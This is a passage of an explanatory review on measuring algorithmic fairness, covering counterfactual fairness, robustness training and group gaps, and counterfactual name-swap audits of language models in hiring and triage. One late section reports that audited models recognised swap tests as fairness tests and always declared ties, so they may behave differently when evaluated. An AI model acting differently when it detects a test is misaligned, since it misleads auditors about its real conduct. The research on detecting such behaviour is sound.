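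They tested their results on the Adult income data with an invented protected attribute, which they assigned to half of the people. To make it affect the features, they changed the recorded race of most people who had it. They then added each kind of bias in turn and trained a counterfactually fair model. To build this model, they trained an ordinary one that used the attribute, ran it once as if the person had the attribute and once as if they didn't, and averaged the two predictions. The fair model had these gaps between the groups, in percentage points:

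| Criterion | With measurement error | With selection on the label | With selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.05 | 13.21 | 14.28 |
| Equalized odds | 9.06 | −0.21 | 7.89 |
| Calibration | −81.58 | 22.25 | 0.40 |

In each column, the gap is close to zero for the criterion that the theory predicts and much larger for the other two.

The gains in accuracy were small. With selection on the label, the fair model was 86.6% accurate on the unbiased data, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model and 86.5% for a model trained without the attribute. With selection on predictors, all three scored 87.0%. With measurement error, the fair model scored 82.0% and the ordinary one 80.3%, but a model trained on unbiased data scored 86.7%.

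Anthis and Veitch built the data to fit their assumptions, so the test can't show how often real data fit them. The test also starts with a counterfactually fair model and checks the group criterion, whereas an auditor would usually need to do the reverse and infer counterfactual fairness from a small gap between groups.

### How far can anyone check the assumptions?

Silva's version of the insurance example showed that this inference can fail. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove the stronger result that no set of independence conditions limits how many decisions would change if people had belonged to another group. For example, if a model accepts half of each group, changing everyone's group might reverse every decision.

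The faithfulness assumption excludes such cases. The usual defence is that effects rarely cancel exactly by chance, but a developer who trains a model to satisfy demographic parity can make them cancel on purpose. The equivalence is therefore least reliable for models optimised for the group criterion. If the causal graph is right, a violation of the matching criterion can still show that a model is not counterfactually fair. Veitch and colleagues likewise describe this kind of condition as necessary but not sufficient.

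Fawkes and Evans also prove that when all the variables are discrete, counterfactually fair models must almost always rely on features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. If the attribute affects every feature, only a constant prediction is counterfactually fair in almost all cases.

Developers can check some parts of a causal graph with ordinary data. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used American census data to test whether race and ethnicity help to predict an outcome once the other features are known. Race and ethnicity helped for nearly all groups when the outcome was enrolment in public health insurance, but much less when it was income. A graph in which group membership adds no information would therefore fit the insurance data poorly.

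However, Pfohl and colleagues warn that such tests may be invalid under selection bias unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works. This is a serious problem for Anthis and Veitch's scheme, which is meant for biased data. An analyst can't tell from the clinic's records how many healthy people were never tested, or from police records how many crimes went unreported.

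Software that infers causal graphs from data often can't distinguish between several that fit equally well. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, ran such software on the Adult data, and one algorithm left the direction of two arrows open, which allows up to four graphs. In one graph gender influences occupation, and in another occupation influences gender. They generated data from both and trained models with some features removed. Removing features always lowered the gap in true positive rates on data from the second graph, but on data from the first it lowered the gap in some cases and raised it by as much as 0.15 in others.

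Common sense can settle some of these questions. Few people would say that a person's job determines their sex, although Monjezi and colleagues suggest that jobs could shape how society perceives gender. Hiring is harder, because experience makes people better qualified but able people also find it easier to get experience, so it isn't clear whether the features cause the outcome or the reverse. Makar and D'Amour's result fits diagnosis from images much better, because pneumonia clearly causes the signs of it on an X-ray.

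Analysts who can't rule out bias can still calculate how much it could affect fairness metrics. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calculates the range of values these metrics could take on the Adult data under selection bias and proxy bias. If the range includes both a large gap and no gap, analysts can't tell from the data whether the model is fair.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that a causal graph can turn any fairness problem into a problem of distribution shift. An expert decides which causal paths from the protected attribute are fair, and the fairest model is the one that would perform best on data without the unfair paths. Robustness and fairness then coincide by definition, but only after the expert has made that moral judgement. The test may also be impossible to run, because data without the unfair paths may be hypothetical.

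## What robustness training does to differences between groups

Researchers have trained models to resist synonym substitutions or attacks and then compared how the models treat different groups. The gaps between groups narrowed in some experiments but barely changed or widened in others. A robustness score might still have worked as a rough guide to fairness if this training had reliably narrowed the gaps.

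### Training text classifiers to ignore synonyms

The most favourable results come from text classifiers. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, 2021) trained classifiers to give the same answer when synonyms replace words in the text. They expected this to make error rates more equal across groups, because a model unaffected by small changes in wording should also rely less on words about gender or sexual orientation.

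Each word has a list of allowed substitutes. Checking every combination is impossible, since a 34-word comment has about 17 billion versions even if each word has only one substitute. For a convolutional network, a fairly simple type of neural network, the researchers used *interval bound propagation*, which works with ranges instead. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's vector could take across its substitutes. It then calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. If a layer computes 2a − b, with a between 0.2 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.1 and 0.9. The last layer gives an upper limit on the loss, and training minimises

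(1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × upper limit on the loss

where λ rises gradually during training. *Certified accuracy* is the share of texts for which the method proves that the model gives the right answer to every allowed version. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, so a text can fail this check even if no substitution would change the answer.

For BERT, a larger language model, the researchers used a method called SAFER. It makes random substitutions during training and certifies a text if the right answer wins by a large enough margin.

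They tested both on Jigsaw Toxicity and Bias in Bios, the datasets that Krishna and colleagues later used to compare prediction sensitivity with people's judgements. In Jigsaw, the groups are the genders and sexual orientations that comments mention. In Bias in Bios, they are men and women. The fairness measure is

True positive gap = sum over groups of |group's true positive rate − overall true positive rate|

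The gap for Jigsaw also includes the same sum for false positive rates, which makes it an equalized odds gap. It can't be compared with the other dataset's gap, because Jigsaw has more groups and its gap counts two kinds of error.

The researchers also tried three methods designed to reduce bias. Instance weighting gives some training examples more influence than others, debiased word vectors remove the direction that separates male words from female ones, and adversarial debiasing penalises a model if a second network can work out the group. These are the results for the convolutional network:

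| Training | Jigsaw, certified accuracy | Jigsaw, equalized odds gap | Bios, certified accuracy | Bios, true positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.270 | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.131 |
| Synonyms | 0.934 | 0.184 | 0.702 | 0.127 |
| Synonyms and gender words | 0.912 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.104 |
| Instance weighting | 0.214 | 0.505 | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.070 | 0.106 |
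| Adversarial debiasing | 0.644 | 0.491 | 0.180 | 0.114 |
| Synonyms + instance weighting | 0.942 | 0.165 | 0.719 | 0.113 |
| Synonyms + debiased word vectors | 0.890 | 0.459 | 0.715 | 0.101 |
| Synonyms + adversarial debiasing | 0.901 | 0.473 | 0.693 | 0.112 |

Synonym training reduced the gap on Jigsaw by almost two thirds, far more than any of the three bias methods did on its own. On Bias in Bios, certified accuracy rose about sixfold, but the gap hardly changed.

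Robustness was a better stand-in for fairness on Jigsaw than on Bias in Bios. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between certified accuracy and the gap was −0.92 on Jigsaw, so the more robust models were nearly always the fairer ones. On Bias in Bios it was only −0.37. The model with debiased word vectors had the lowest certified accuracy there, but its gap was smaller than that of the model with plain synonym training. Even on Jigsaw, certified accuracy is a poor predictor of the size of the gap. It rose from 0.270 to 0.901 between two of the models while the gap only fell from 0.508 to 0.473, and another model with a certified accuracy of 0.912 had half that gap.

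BERT is a clearer counterexample. With ordinary training, its certified accuracy on Jigsaw was 0.950 and its gap was 0.553, both higher than for any of the convolutional networks, though the comparison is rough because the certification methods differ. SAFER roughly halved BERT's gap, to 0.286, while raising its certified accuracy by less than two points.

### Did the Jigsaw classifier become fairer or just flag less?

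Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that their gap measures do not reflect how well a model performs. This matters for Jigsaw because only about 8% of its comments are toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would have a certified accuracy of about 0.92 and an equalized odds gap of zero.

The synonym-trained network still separated toxic comments from harmless ones fairly well. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was 0.913, down from 0.957 with ordinary training. But this figure doesn't show how many comments the network flags. The gap in false positive rates between groups fell from 0.197 to 0.005, which could mean that the network treated the groups much more equally or that it rarely flagged anything. The main results give only the gaps, not the rates themselves, so they don't show which explanation is right.

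The researchers also tried adding gender pairs such as "he" and "she" to the lists of substitutes. The original lists mostly leave out such swaps. For example, the list for "girl" includes "women" but not "boy". If ignoring gendered words makes a classifier fairer, this change should reduce the gap. On Bias in Bios, the gap fell from 0.127 to 0.104 for the convolutional network and from 0.134 to 0.097 for BERT. But on Jigsaw, it rose from 0.184 to 0.237 for the convolutional network and from 0.286 to 0.347 for BERT.

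The researchers suggest that the added pairs may have helped only with comments about men and women, because they covered only male and female words, while the Jigsaw gap also includes non-binary people and several sexual orientations. This explains why the other groups might not benefit, but not why the total gap grew. Both models with gender words also had a higher area under the curve than those without, and for the convolutional network the whole increase in the gap came from false positives. That would be consistent with the model flagging more comments again, but nobody has checked.

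Some evidence suggests that the synonym-trained classifiers did rely less on gender. The researchers used LIME, a method that estimates which words mattered most to a prediction, on 488 Jigsaw comments. Gendered words appeared among the five most important words 37 times for the ordinary convolutional network and 23 times for the synonym-trained one. However, the researchers chose comments that the ordinary network had wrongly flagged as toxic and the synonym-trained one had classified correctly, so the training was already known to have helped in these cases.

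### People who are easier to misclassify

Robustness can also be something that groups have in unequal amounts. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues measure how far each person is from the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. For a change of size τ, they define a group's robustness bias as

|share of the group further than τ from the boundary − share of everyone else further than τ|

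counting only people whom the model classifies correctly. They give an example of two classifiers that are both 100% accurate. An attacker with a fixed limit on changes can fool the first classifier on 70% of one group and 30% of the other, so its robustness bias is 0.4. The second classifier is vulnerable for 30% of each group, so its bias is zero. Both satisfy equalized odds, because neither makes any mistakes on unaltered inputs.

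Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for a large neural network. An attack that succeeds gives an upper limit on it, and randomized smoothing gives a lower limit for a smoothed version of the model. The researchers checked both methods against exact distances for logistic regression, using 151 groups from five sets of image labels. Some groups were types of object and others were people of one gender or race. The attacks correctly identified whether a group was above or below average in robustness in 125 cases and smoothing did so in 101, compared with about 75 expected from guessing.

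They then tested larger networks that predicted a person's age group from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Photographs of people labelled "black" were closer to the decision boundary than others in every model, and photographs of people labelled "asian" were further away. So blur or poor lighting might cause more errors for black people, even if error rates on clean photographs were equal across groups. Predictions were also unusually robust for children and unusually fragile for people aged 40 to 60, so some of the difference by race could come from age if the racial groups in the dataset have different mixes of ages.

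Nanda and colleagues call their measure "orthogonal and complementary" to the usual fairness criteria. It covers a type of unfairness that matters most where attacks or poor-quality inputs are likely. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that giving an underrepresented group more influence in training can make that group easier to attack, so fixing one kind of inequality can worsen the other.

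### Why adversarial training hurts the harder class

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to do as much damage as possible, doesn't spread its benefits evenly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with equal numbers from ten classes. These are the error rates for two of the classes:

| | Cats | Cars |
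|---|---|---|
| Clean photos, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Clean photos, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacked photos, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked photos, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Robustness training reduced accuracy on clean photos more for cats than for cars, and it gave cat photos much less protection from attacks. A model with a better average robustness score therefore had a much larger gap between classes.

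Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a simple case. Suppose a model separates two equally common classes using a single number. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one.

If an attacker can move every example by up to 1, the worst attack moves each class towards the other, so the model has to separate classes with means of −1 and 1. The best threshold is then 0.24. On clean data, this new threshold misclassifies 1% of the easy class and 19% of the hard class. The hard class is more spread out, so moving the threshold into it adds fewer errors than moving it into the tightly packed easy class.

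Later work mostly supports this pattern. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets and types of network, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that training against larger attacks makes the classes more unequal. Randomized smoothing, which Yeom and Fredrikson used to guarantee individual fairness, can also widen the gaps between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that with heavy smoothing a network correctly classified 68% of ships but only 22% of cats.

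The gap can be narrowed without giving up robustness, though. Xu and colleagues gave the worst classes more weight and trained against larger attacks on them. Error on attacked photos fell from 82.7% to 69.5% for the worst class and slightly, from 56.4% to 52.7%, on average. But average error on clean photos rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

Classes are also different from demographic groups. If the classes in the simple example were qualified and unqualified applicants, adversarial training would make the model reject more qualified people. This could happen at the same rate for men and women, in which case the model would still satisfy equalized odds. A gap between groups would appear if one group's qualified members were harder to recognise.

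### GF-Score and four ways to measure a gap

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, propose a standard way to report how evenly a model's robustness is spread. They start with a score for each image:

score = √(π/2) × (confidence in the right class − highest confidence in any other class)

The score is zero if the model gets the image wrong. Otherwise it is a lower limit on how much the image would have to change before the prediction did. Averaging over the images in each class gives a score for that class, and four measures then summarise the differences:

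- **Robustness Disparity Index:** the highest class score minus the lowest.
- **Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient:** the average difference between two classes, divided by twice the mean score. It is zero if all classes are equal.
- **Worst-Case Class Robustness:** the lowest class score.
- **Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score:** the mean score minus a penalty, here half the disparity index.

Shah and colleagues tested 17 robust models on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cats were the least robust class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. Models with higher average robustness tended to have a higher disparity index, which they present as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness.

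Their own tables show that this depends on which measure they use. Across the CIFAR-10 models, average robustness has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the disparity index but −0.81 with the Gini coefficient. Two of the models show why:

| | Wu2020 | Augustin_WRN_ext |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| Most robust class | 0.158 | 0.654 |
| Least robust class | 0.047 | 0.335 |
| Disparity index | 0.111 | 0.319 |
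| Gini coefficient | 0.194 | 0.105 |

Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the "most fair" because it has the lowest disparity index. But the other model's least robust class is more than twice as robust as Wu2020's most robust one. Tripling every class's score would triple the disparity index but leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. A model with no robustness for any class would have a disparity index of zero, the best possible score.

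The groups here are all types of object, such as cats and cars. An auditor could apply the same formulas to racial groups, but the result would show how well the model resists changes to each group's images, not whether its error rates on unaltered images are equal across groups.

### Adversarial training with men and women as the groups

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested demographic groups directly. They trained models on the Adult income data without using people's recorded sex. Their attacks changed six numeric features, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They also trained a version with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. These are the averages over three runs for logistic regression, where a positive gap means a higher rate for men:

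| Training | Correct predictions that the attack made wrong | Demographic parity gap, clean data | Demographic parity gap, under attack | True positive gap, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3% | 19.0 points | 23.9 points | 12.2 points |
| Adversarial | 2.4% | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | 17.3 points |
| Adversarial with a parity limit | 1.9% | 9.1 points | 9.2 points | −3.0 points |

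Adversarial training made the model much more resistant to attack but left the demographic parity gap on clean data almost unchanged. The same happened with a small neural network, where the attack's success rate fell from 18.6% to 3.3% while the gap fell only from 18.6 to 18.3 points. The attacks never changed categories such as marital status and family relationship, which Begley and colleagues found can act as proxies for sex, so training against the attacks did not directly penalize the use of those proxies.

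The last two rows are the best evidence here against using robustness as a measure of fairness. The models are almost equally robust, but one has twice the demographic parity gap of the other. An auditor who saw only the attack success rates couldn't tell which model had the larger gap.

The true positive gap seems to have grown under adversarial training, but it varied by more than four points between runs, so the increase could be due to chance. Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier experiment on the Adult data in which adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds. The parity limit worked mostly by lowering men's rate of favourable predictions, which fell by 8.4 points while women's rose by only about one point.

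Adversarial training kept the demographic parity gap steady under attack. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) offers a partial explanation. For some people, an attack on accuracy and an attack on fairness push the prediction in the same direction, so defending against one also defends against the other. A steady gap is useful if someone might tamper with the inputs, but adversarial training can keep a large gap steady as easily as a small one.

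Whether adversarial training helps or harms a minority can also depend on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified classifier with two features. One feature always matches the right answer, and the other usually does, like the background in photographs of water birds and land birds. The minority is the birds on the wrong background, such as water birds on land. When the link between bird and background was moderate, adversarial training that limited the change to each feature made the classifier rely less on the background. When the link was very strong, it did so only if the birds themselves were easy enough to tell apart.

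A robustness score wouldn't be a measure of fairness even if robustness training narrowed the gap between groups on every dataset. Exercise tends to lower both weight and blood pressure, but a doctor can't determine a patient's blood pressure by weighing them. The Jigsaw results are a good reason for a developer to try synonym training on a toxicity classifier, but the developer would still have to compare the groups' error rates, as Pruksachatkun and colleagues did, to find out whether the gap had narrowed.

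## Separating demographic bias from general sensitivity in language models

Auditors often test language models for discrimination with a version of the attribute flip. They swap a name, a pronoun or a stated group in a prompt and count how many answers change. For example, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to a description of an emergency patient, such as a note that the patient is uninsured, and checks whether the model's triage decision changes.

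The resulting flip rate is ambiguous. Suppose two hiring models each change 150 of 1,000 answers when a woman's name replaces a man's:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change from yes to no | 75 | 140 |
| Answers that change from no to yes | 75 | 10 |
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Net change in acceptance rate | 0 points | −13 points |

Model 2 clearly disadvantages women. Model 1 might just be unstable, in which case rewording the applications or rerunning the same prompts would also change many of its answers. Or it might turn women down for 75 engineering jobs and men down for 75 nursing jobs, which would be discrimination even though the net change is zero.

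Real models differ in similar ways. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five language models on 9,346 emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records. Each case had a male and a female version with different first names, and the models rated its urgency on a five-level scale. The audit's flip rates and its ratios of flips in each direction imply these figures for three of the models:

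| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

DeepSeek had the lowest flip rate of the three models but the clearest bias. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. It was also well calibrated, because the hospital had admitted nearly equal shares of the women and men DeepSeek placed at each urgency level. An auditor who checked only calibration or the flip rate could have missed the bias.

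### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that no edit to a prompt changes only a person's group. An auditor can't change gender directly, only the words that express it, and language models often change their answers after small changes in wording. In causal inference, such an edit is called a *compound treatment* because it combines the change the auditor cares about with an incidental change to the text. The auditor can also make the same change in many ways, such as by replacing the pronouns or adding the word "female". Each could have a different effect, so "the effect of gender on the answer" isn't a single quantity.

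Medical trials have a similar problem, because taking a pill can affect patients whatever is in it, and researchers deal with this by giving some patients a placebo. Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase in roughly the same way:

1. Calculate what share of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) the swap changes.
2. Have another language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share of tokens and keeping the meaning.
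3. Test whether the swap changes the model's output more than the paraphrase does.

One swap changed a single token in a question about pain after sneezing, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". The edits should match in length because longer paraphrases cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the prompt would therefore make the swap look harmless.

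Because a flip rate misses changes that don't cross the threshold between answers, Yang and colleagues also use two kinds of measure based on the model's probabilities:

- **Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD)** is the distance between two sets of probabilities, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If the chance of a yes falls from 95% to 85%, the JSD is about 0.02.
- **A regression coefficient** gives the average shift and its direction. It uses the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. With d = +1 for a swap to female and d = −1 for a swap to male, the equation is

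  Change in log-odds = β × d + error

JSD, the flip rate and the three other measures that Yang and colleagues calculate measure the size of a change but not which group benefits. Only β has a sign that shows which group benefits.

To check that the method could detect an obvious effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of another's, far more than paraphrasing did. Making the patient a year older had almost no detectable effect on the answers to the same question.

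### What happens to earlier findings

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on 919 medical exam questions from MedQA in which gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference, about seven questions, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases for comparison, readers might well have concluded that gender affected about one answer in seven.

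In a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, the swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The larger model was more robust overall than the smaller one, but it showed clearer evidence of sensitivity to gender.

Yang and colleagues next reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes to gender and writing style affected language models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. They used four kinds of edit and five measures, and testing each combination gave 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for the smaller model when the edit added exclamations and other colourful language. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

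Rerunning the same prompts would have been a weaker control than paraphrasing them. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than rerunning did, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Twelve of those 14 were not significant when compared with the paraphrases. Some of this gap may arise because the two comparisons used different statistics.

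The method did find gender bias in Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer for only about 31 more biographies (0.7 percentage points) than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a shift far too consistent to be chance.

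A shift of 0.5 in log-odds would reduce a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%. The shift rarely changed an answer because the model was usually very confident, with log-odds that typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies. It could matter more if an employer ranked people by score or if many cases were borderline. For the smaller Qwen3-8B on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the shift was also about 0.5, but the excess flip rate was not significant. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Exposing the Unsaid* that inspecting single outputs can hide biases in a model's less likely responses.

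### A consistent shift can look like noise

The final reanalysis, of DiscrimEval, is less convincing. This benchmark describes 70 high-stakes decisions about a person and changes the person's race, gender or age. An earlier audit used it to report discrimination by Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues compared 14 other profiles with a white, 60-year-old man and found that none had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. Yet for the larger Llama model, changing the person's race to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%.

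Unsigned tests can miss a shift like this. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a yes in every scenario. Changing the person's race raises every chance to 73%, while a paraphrase raises half of them to 73% and lowers the other half to 27%. JSD can't distinguish the two edits because the changes are the same size, but only the first favours a group. Yang and colleagues used only unsigned tests here because they thought the regression was less suited to comparing many profiles with one reference profile. They report the average shifts but don't test whether those shifts differ from the average shift after a paraphrase. The DiscrimEval results are therefore not good evidence that the models treated the groups alike.

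Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give an equation that explains why flip rates are so insensitive. Let p be the chance that a model says yes to the male version of a case and q the chance that it says yes to the female version. If the model answers each version once, then

Expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ × [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the probabilities that two runs of the same version would disagree. The flip rate is therefore the average disagreement between reruns plus the square of the gender effect. If p is 60% and q is 50% in every case, women have a 10-point disadvantage, but the expected flip rate is 50%, compared with 49% from rerun disagreement alone.

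An auditor who reruns only one version can get an even more misleading result. Suppose the chance of a yes is 60% for the male version (p) and 70% for the female version (q). Rerunning the male version changes the answer 48% of the time, while swapping the gender changes it 46% of the time. The swap appears to have less effect than rerunning the same version, although it raises the chance of a yes by 10 points.

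DeepSeek's results in the triage audit fit this pattern. In another condition, Young and Matthews removed every patient's name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with "they". The two versions of each case should then have been identical, so the remaining flips were probably noise. DeepSeek's flip rate was 11.9%, almost the same as the 12.0% with the gender swap. But these flips went equally in both directions, whereas the gender-swap flips went against women 2.15 times as often as against men.

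In the audit, any flip rate above 5% counts as evidence of sensitivity to gender. For DeepSeek, most of the flips may have been noise, and the evidence of bias comes from their direction. In the gender-swap condition, the two directions differed by 4.4 points. In a yes-or-no decision, a uniform shift of that size would add only about 0.2 points to the flip rate. This comparison is rough, because removing age could also have changed how noisy the model was.

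Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, a signed test. If gender has no effect, each changed answer is equally likely to have moved in either direction. A split of 140 to 10 would then be practically impossible, while 75 to 75 would be unremarkable. As they point out, a signed test can still miss effects that cancel across cases. An auditor who suspects that a model steers women away from engineering and men away from nursing should test the two occupations separately.

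### Objections to the paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase may not be a neutral comparison. Yang and colleagues accept that even a small rewording of a medical case can change its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The baseline then includes real effects of meaning, so a demographic swap needs a larger effect to stand out. Their replication of Q-Pain, an older study of racial bias in pain treatment by GPT-2, may illustrate this. Five of the 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and for four of those five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. Yang and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether race caused the original differences. But all 28 paraphrase comparisons showed a significant change in the average chance of refusing treatment at the ordinary 5% level, so the rewordings seem to have shifted the answers in consistent directions, which doesn't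 rule out an effect of race.

The baseline also makes bias harder to detect in unstable models. If a gender swap flips 5% of a model's answers, the effect stands out when paraphrases flip 1% but not when they flip 15%. A developer could therefore make a model look less biased by making it less robust. Measuring robustness shows how much change to expect without any demographic edit, but an auditor can't use poor robustness to excuse a consistent disadvantage.

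The experiments also have limits. MedPerturb has only 100 patient descriptions, so one extra flip changes the flip rate by a percentage point. On one of the questions, the smaller model said yes to 99 of the 100 original prompts, which limited what the flip rate could show. In simulations, JSD was much better at detecting effects, but it requires the model's output probabilities, which companies don't provide for some commercial models, including Claude. Yang and colleagues say a null result doesn't necessarily mean there is no effect. They also measure only sensitivity and don't settle when an answer should depend on a person's group.

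### Audits of newer models

Some audits of newer models include a baseline and calculate how large a difference they could have missed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, some of them with several settings. It used the 50 main Q-Pain cases and six new ones, and gave each patient one of four races and one of two sexes, either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a weaker correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients.

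The audit also used equivalence tests, which can support a claim that any difference is smaller than a stated amount. On the Q-Pain cases, the tests ruled out differences in rated pain of more than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. For the decision to offer an opioid, they ruled out only differences of more than about 16 percentage points across all the comparisons. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models rate pain almost equally on these cases, but much weaker evidence that they offer opioids equally often.

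Changing the patient's identity typically flipped 0.5 percentage points more answers than rerunning the same prompt. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues' equation implies that this difference could come from shifts of about 7 points in the probability of a "yes" in each case (0.07² ≈ 0.005), some up and some down. It could also be sampling error. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's identity. The white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

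Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. To find out what they could have missed, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They estimated a gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but their estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the 0.067 positions that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported, but they couldn't rule out one that large in lending or triage.

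Their controls also reveal a problem with obvious swap tests. When the models ranked identical applications under names suggesting different races, they always declared a tie. They also always declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties weren't specific to race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie might therefore show how a model behaves in a recognisable test but be weak evidence of how it would rank ordinary applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran got more informative results by mixing applications of different quality and balancing the names across many rankings. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect they found.

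Baselines also matter when developers try to reduce bias. In the triage audit, an instruction to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3%. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender, but the flips were almost evenly split between women and men, so the instruction may have just made the model more erratic. Rerunning identical cases with the same instruction would help distinguish these explanations. Demir and colleagues found that standard alignment training improved language models' responses overall but widened the differences in response quality between prompts that differed in demographics. Comparing paraphrases before and after training would show whether sensitivity to wording had grown as well.

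### Do arbitrary changes wrong anyone?

Even if an audit establishes that a model's flips favour no group, including within particular occupations or illnesses, the model could still be arbitrary towards individuals. Like the hash rule for hiring, it could satisfy every group criterion and yet recommend seeing a doctor to only one of two patients with the same symptoms, because she wrote "fairly" instead of "somewhat".

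A related problem is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study that trained 1,500 medical models, warns that these conflicts can make treatment inconsistent and harm patients. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models make very different predictions for someone, none of them can predict reliably for that person, however accurate they are on average. If an applicant's result depends on which of these models a company happened to choose, the applicant could reasonably object that nothing about them explains the decision.

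Arbitrary decisions can be fair when people have equal claims and equal chances. If two equally sick patients need the last hospital bed, tossing a coin may be the fairest way to choose. But many medical and hiring questions have better and worse answers, and a patient who needs treatment has a stronger claim to it than one who doesn't. A model that always responds badly to a certain style of writing also doesn't give everyone an equal chance.

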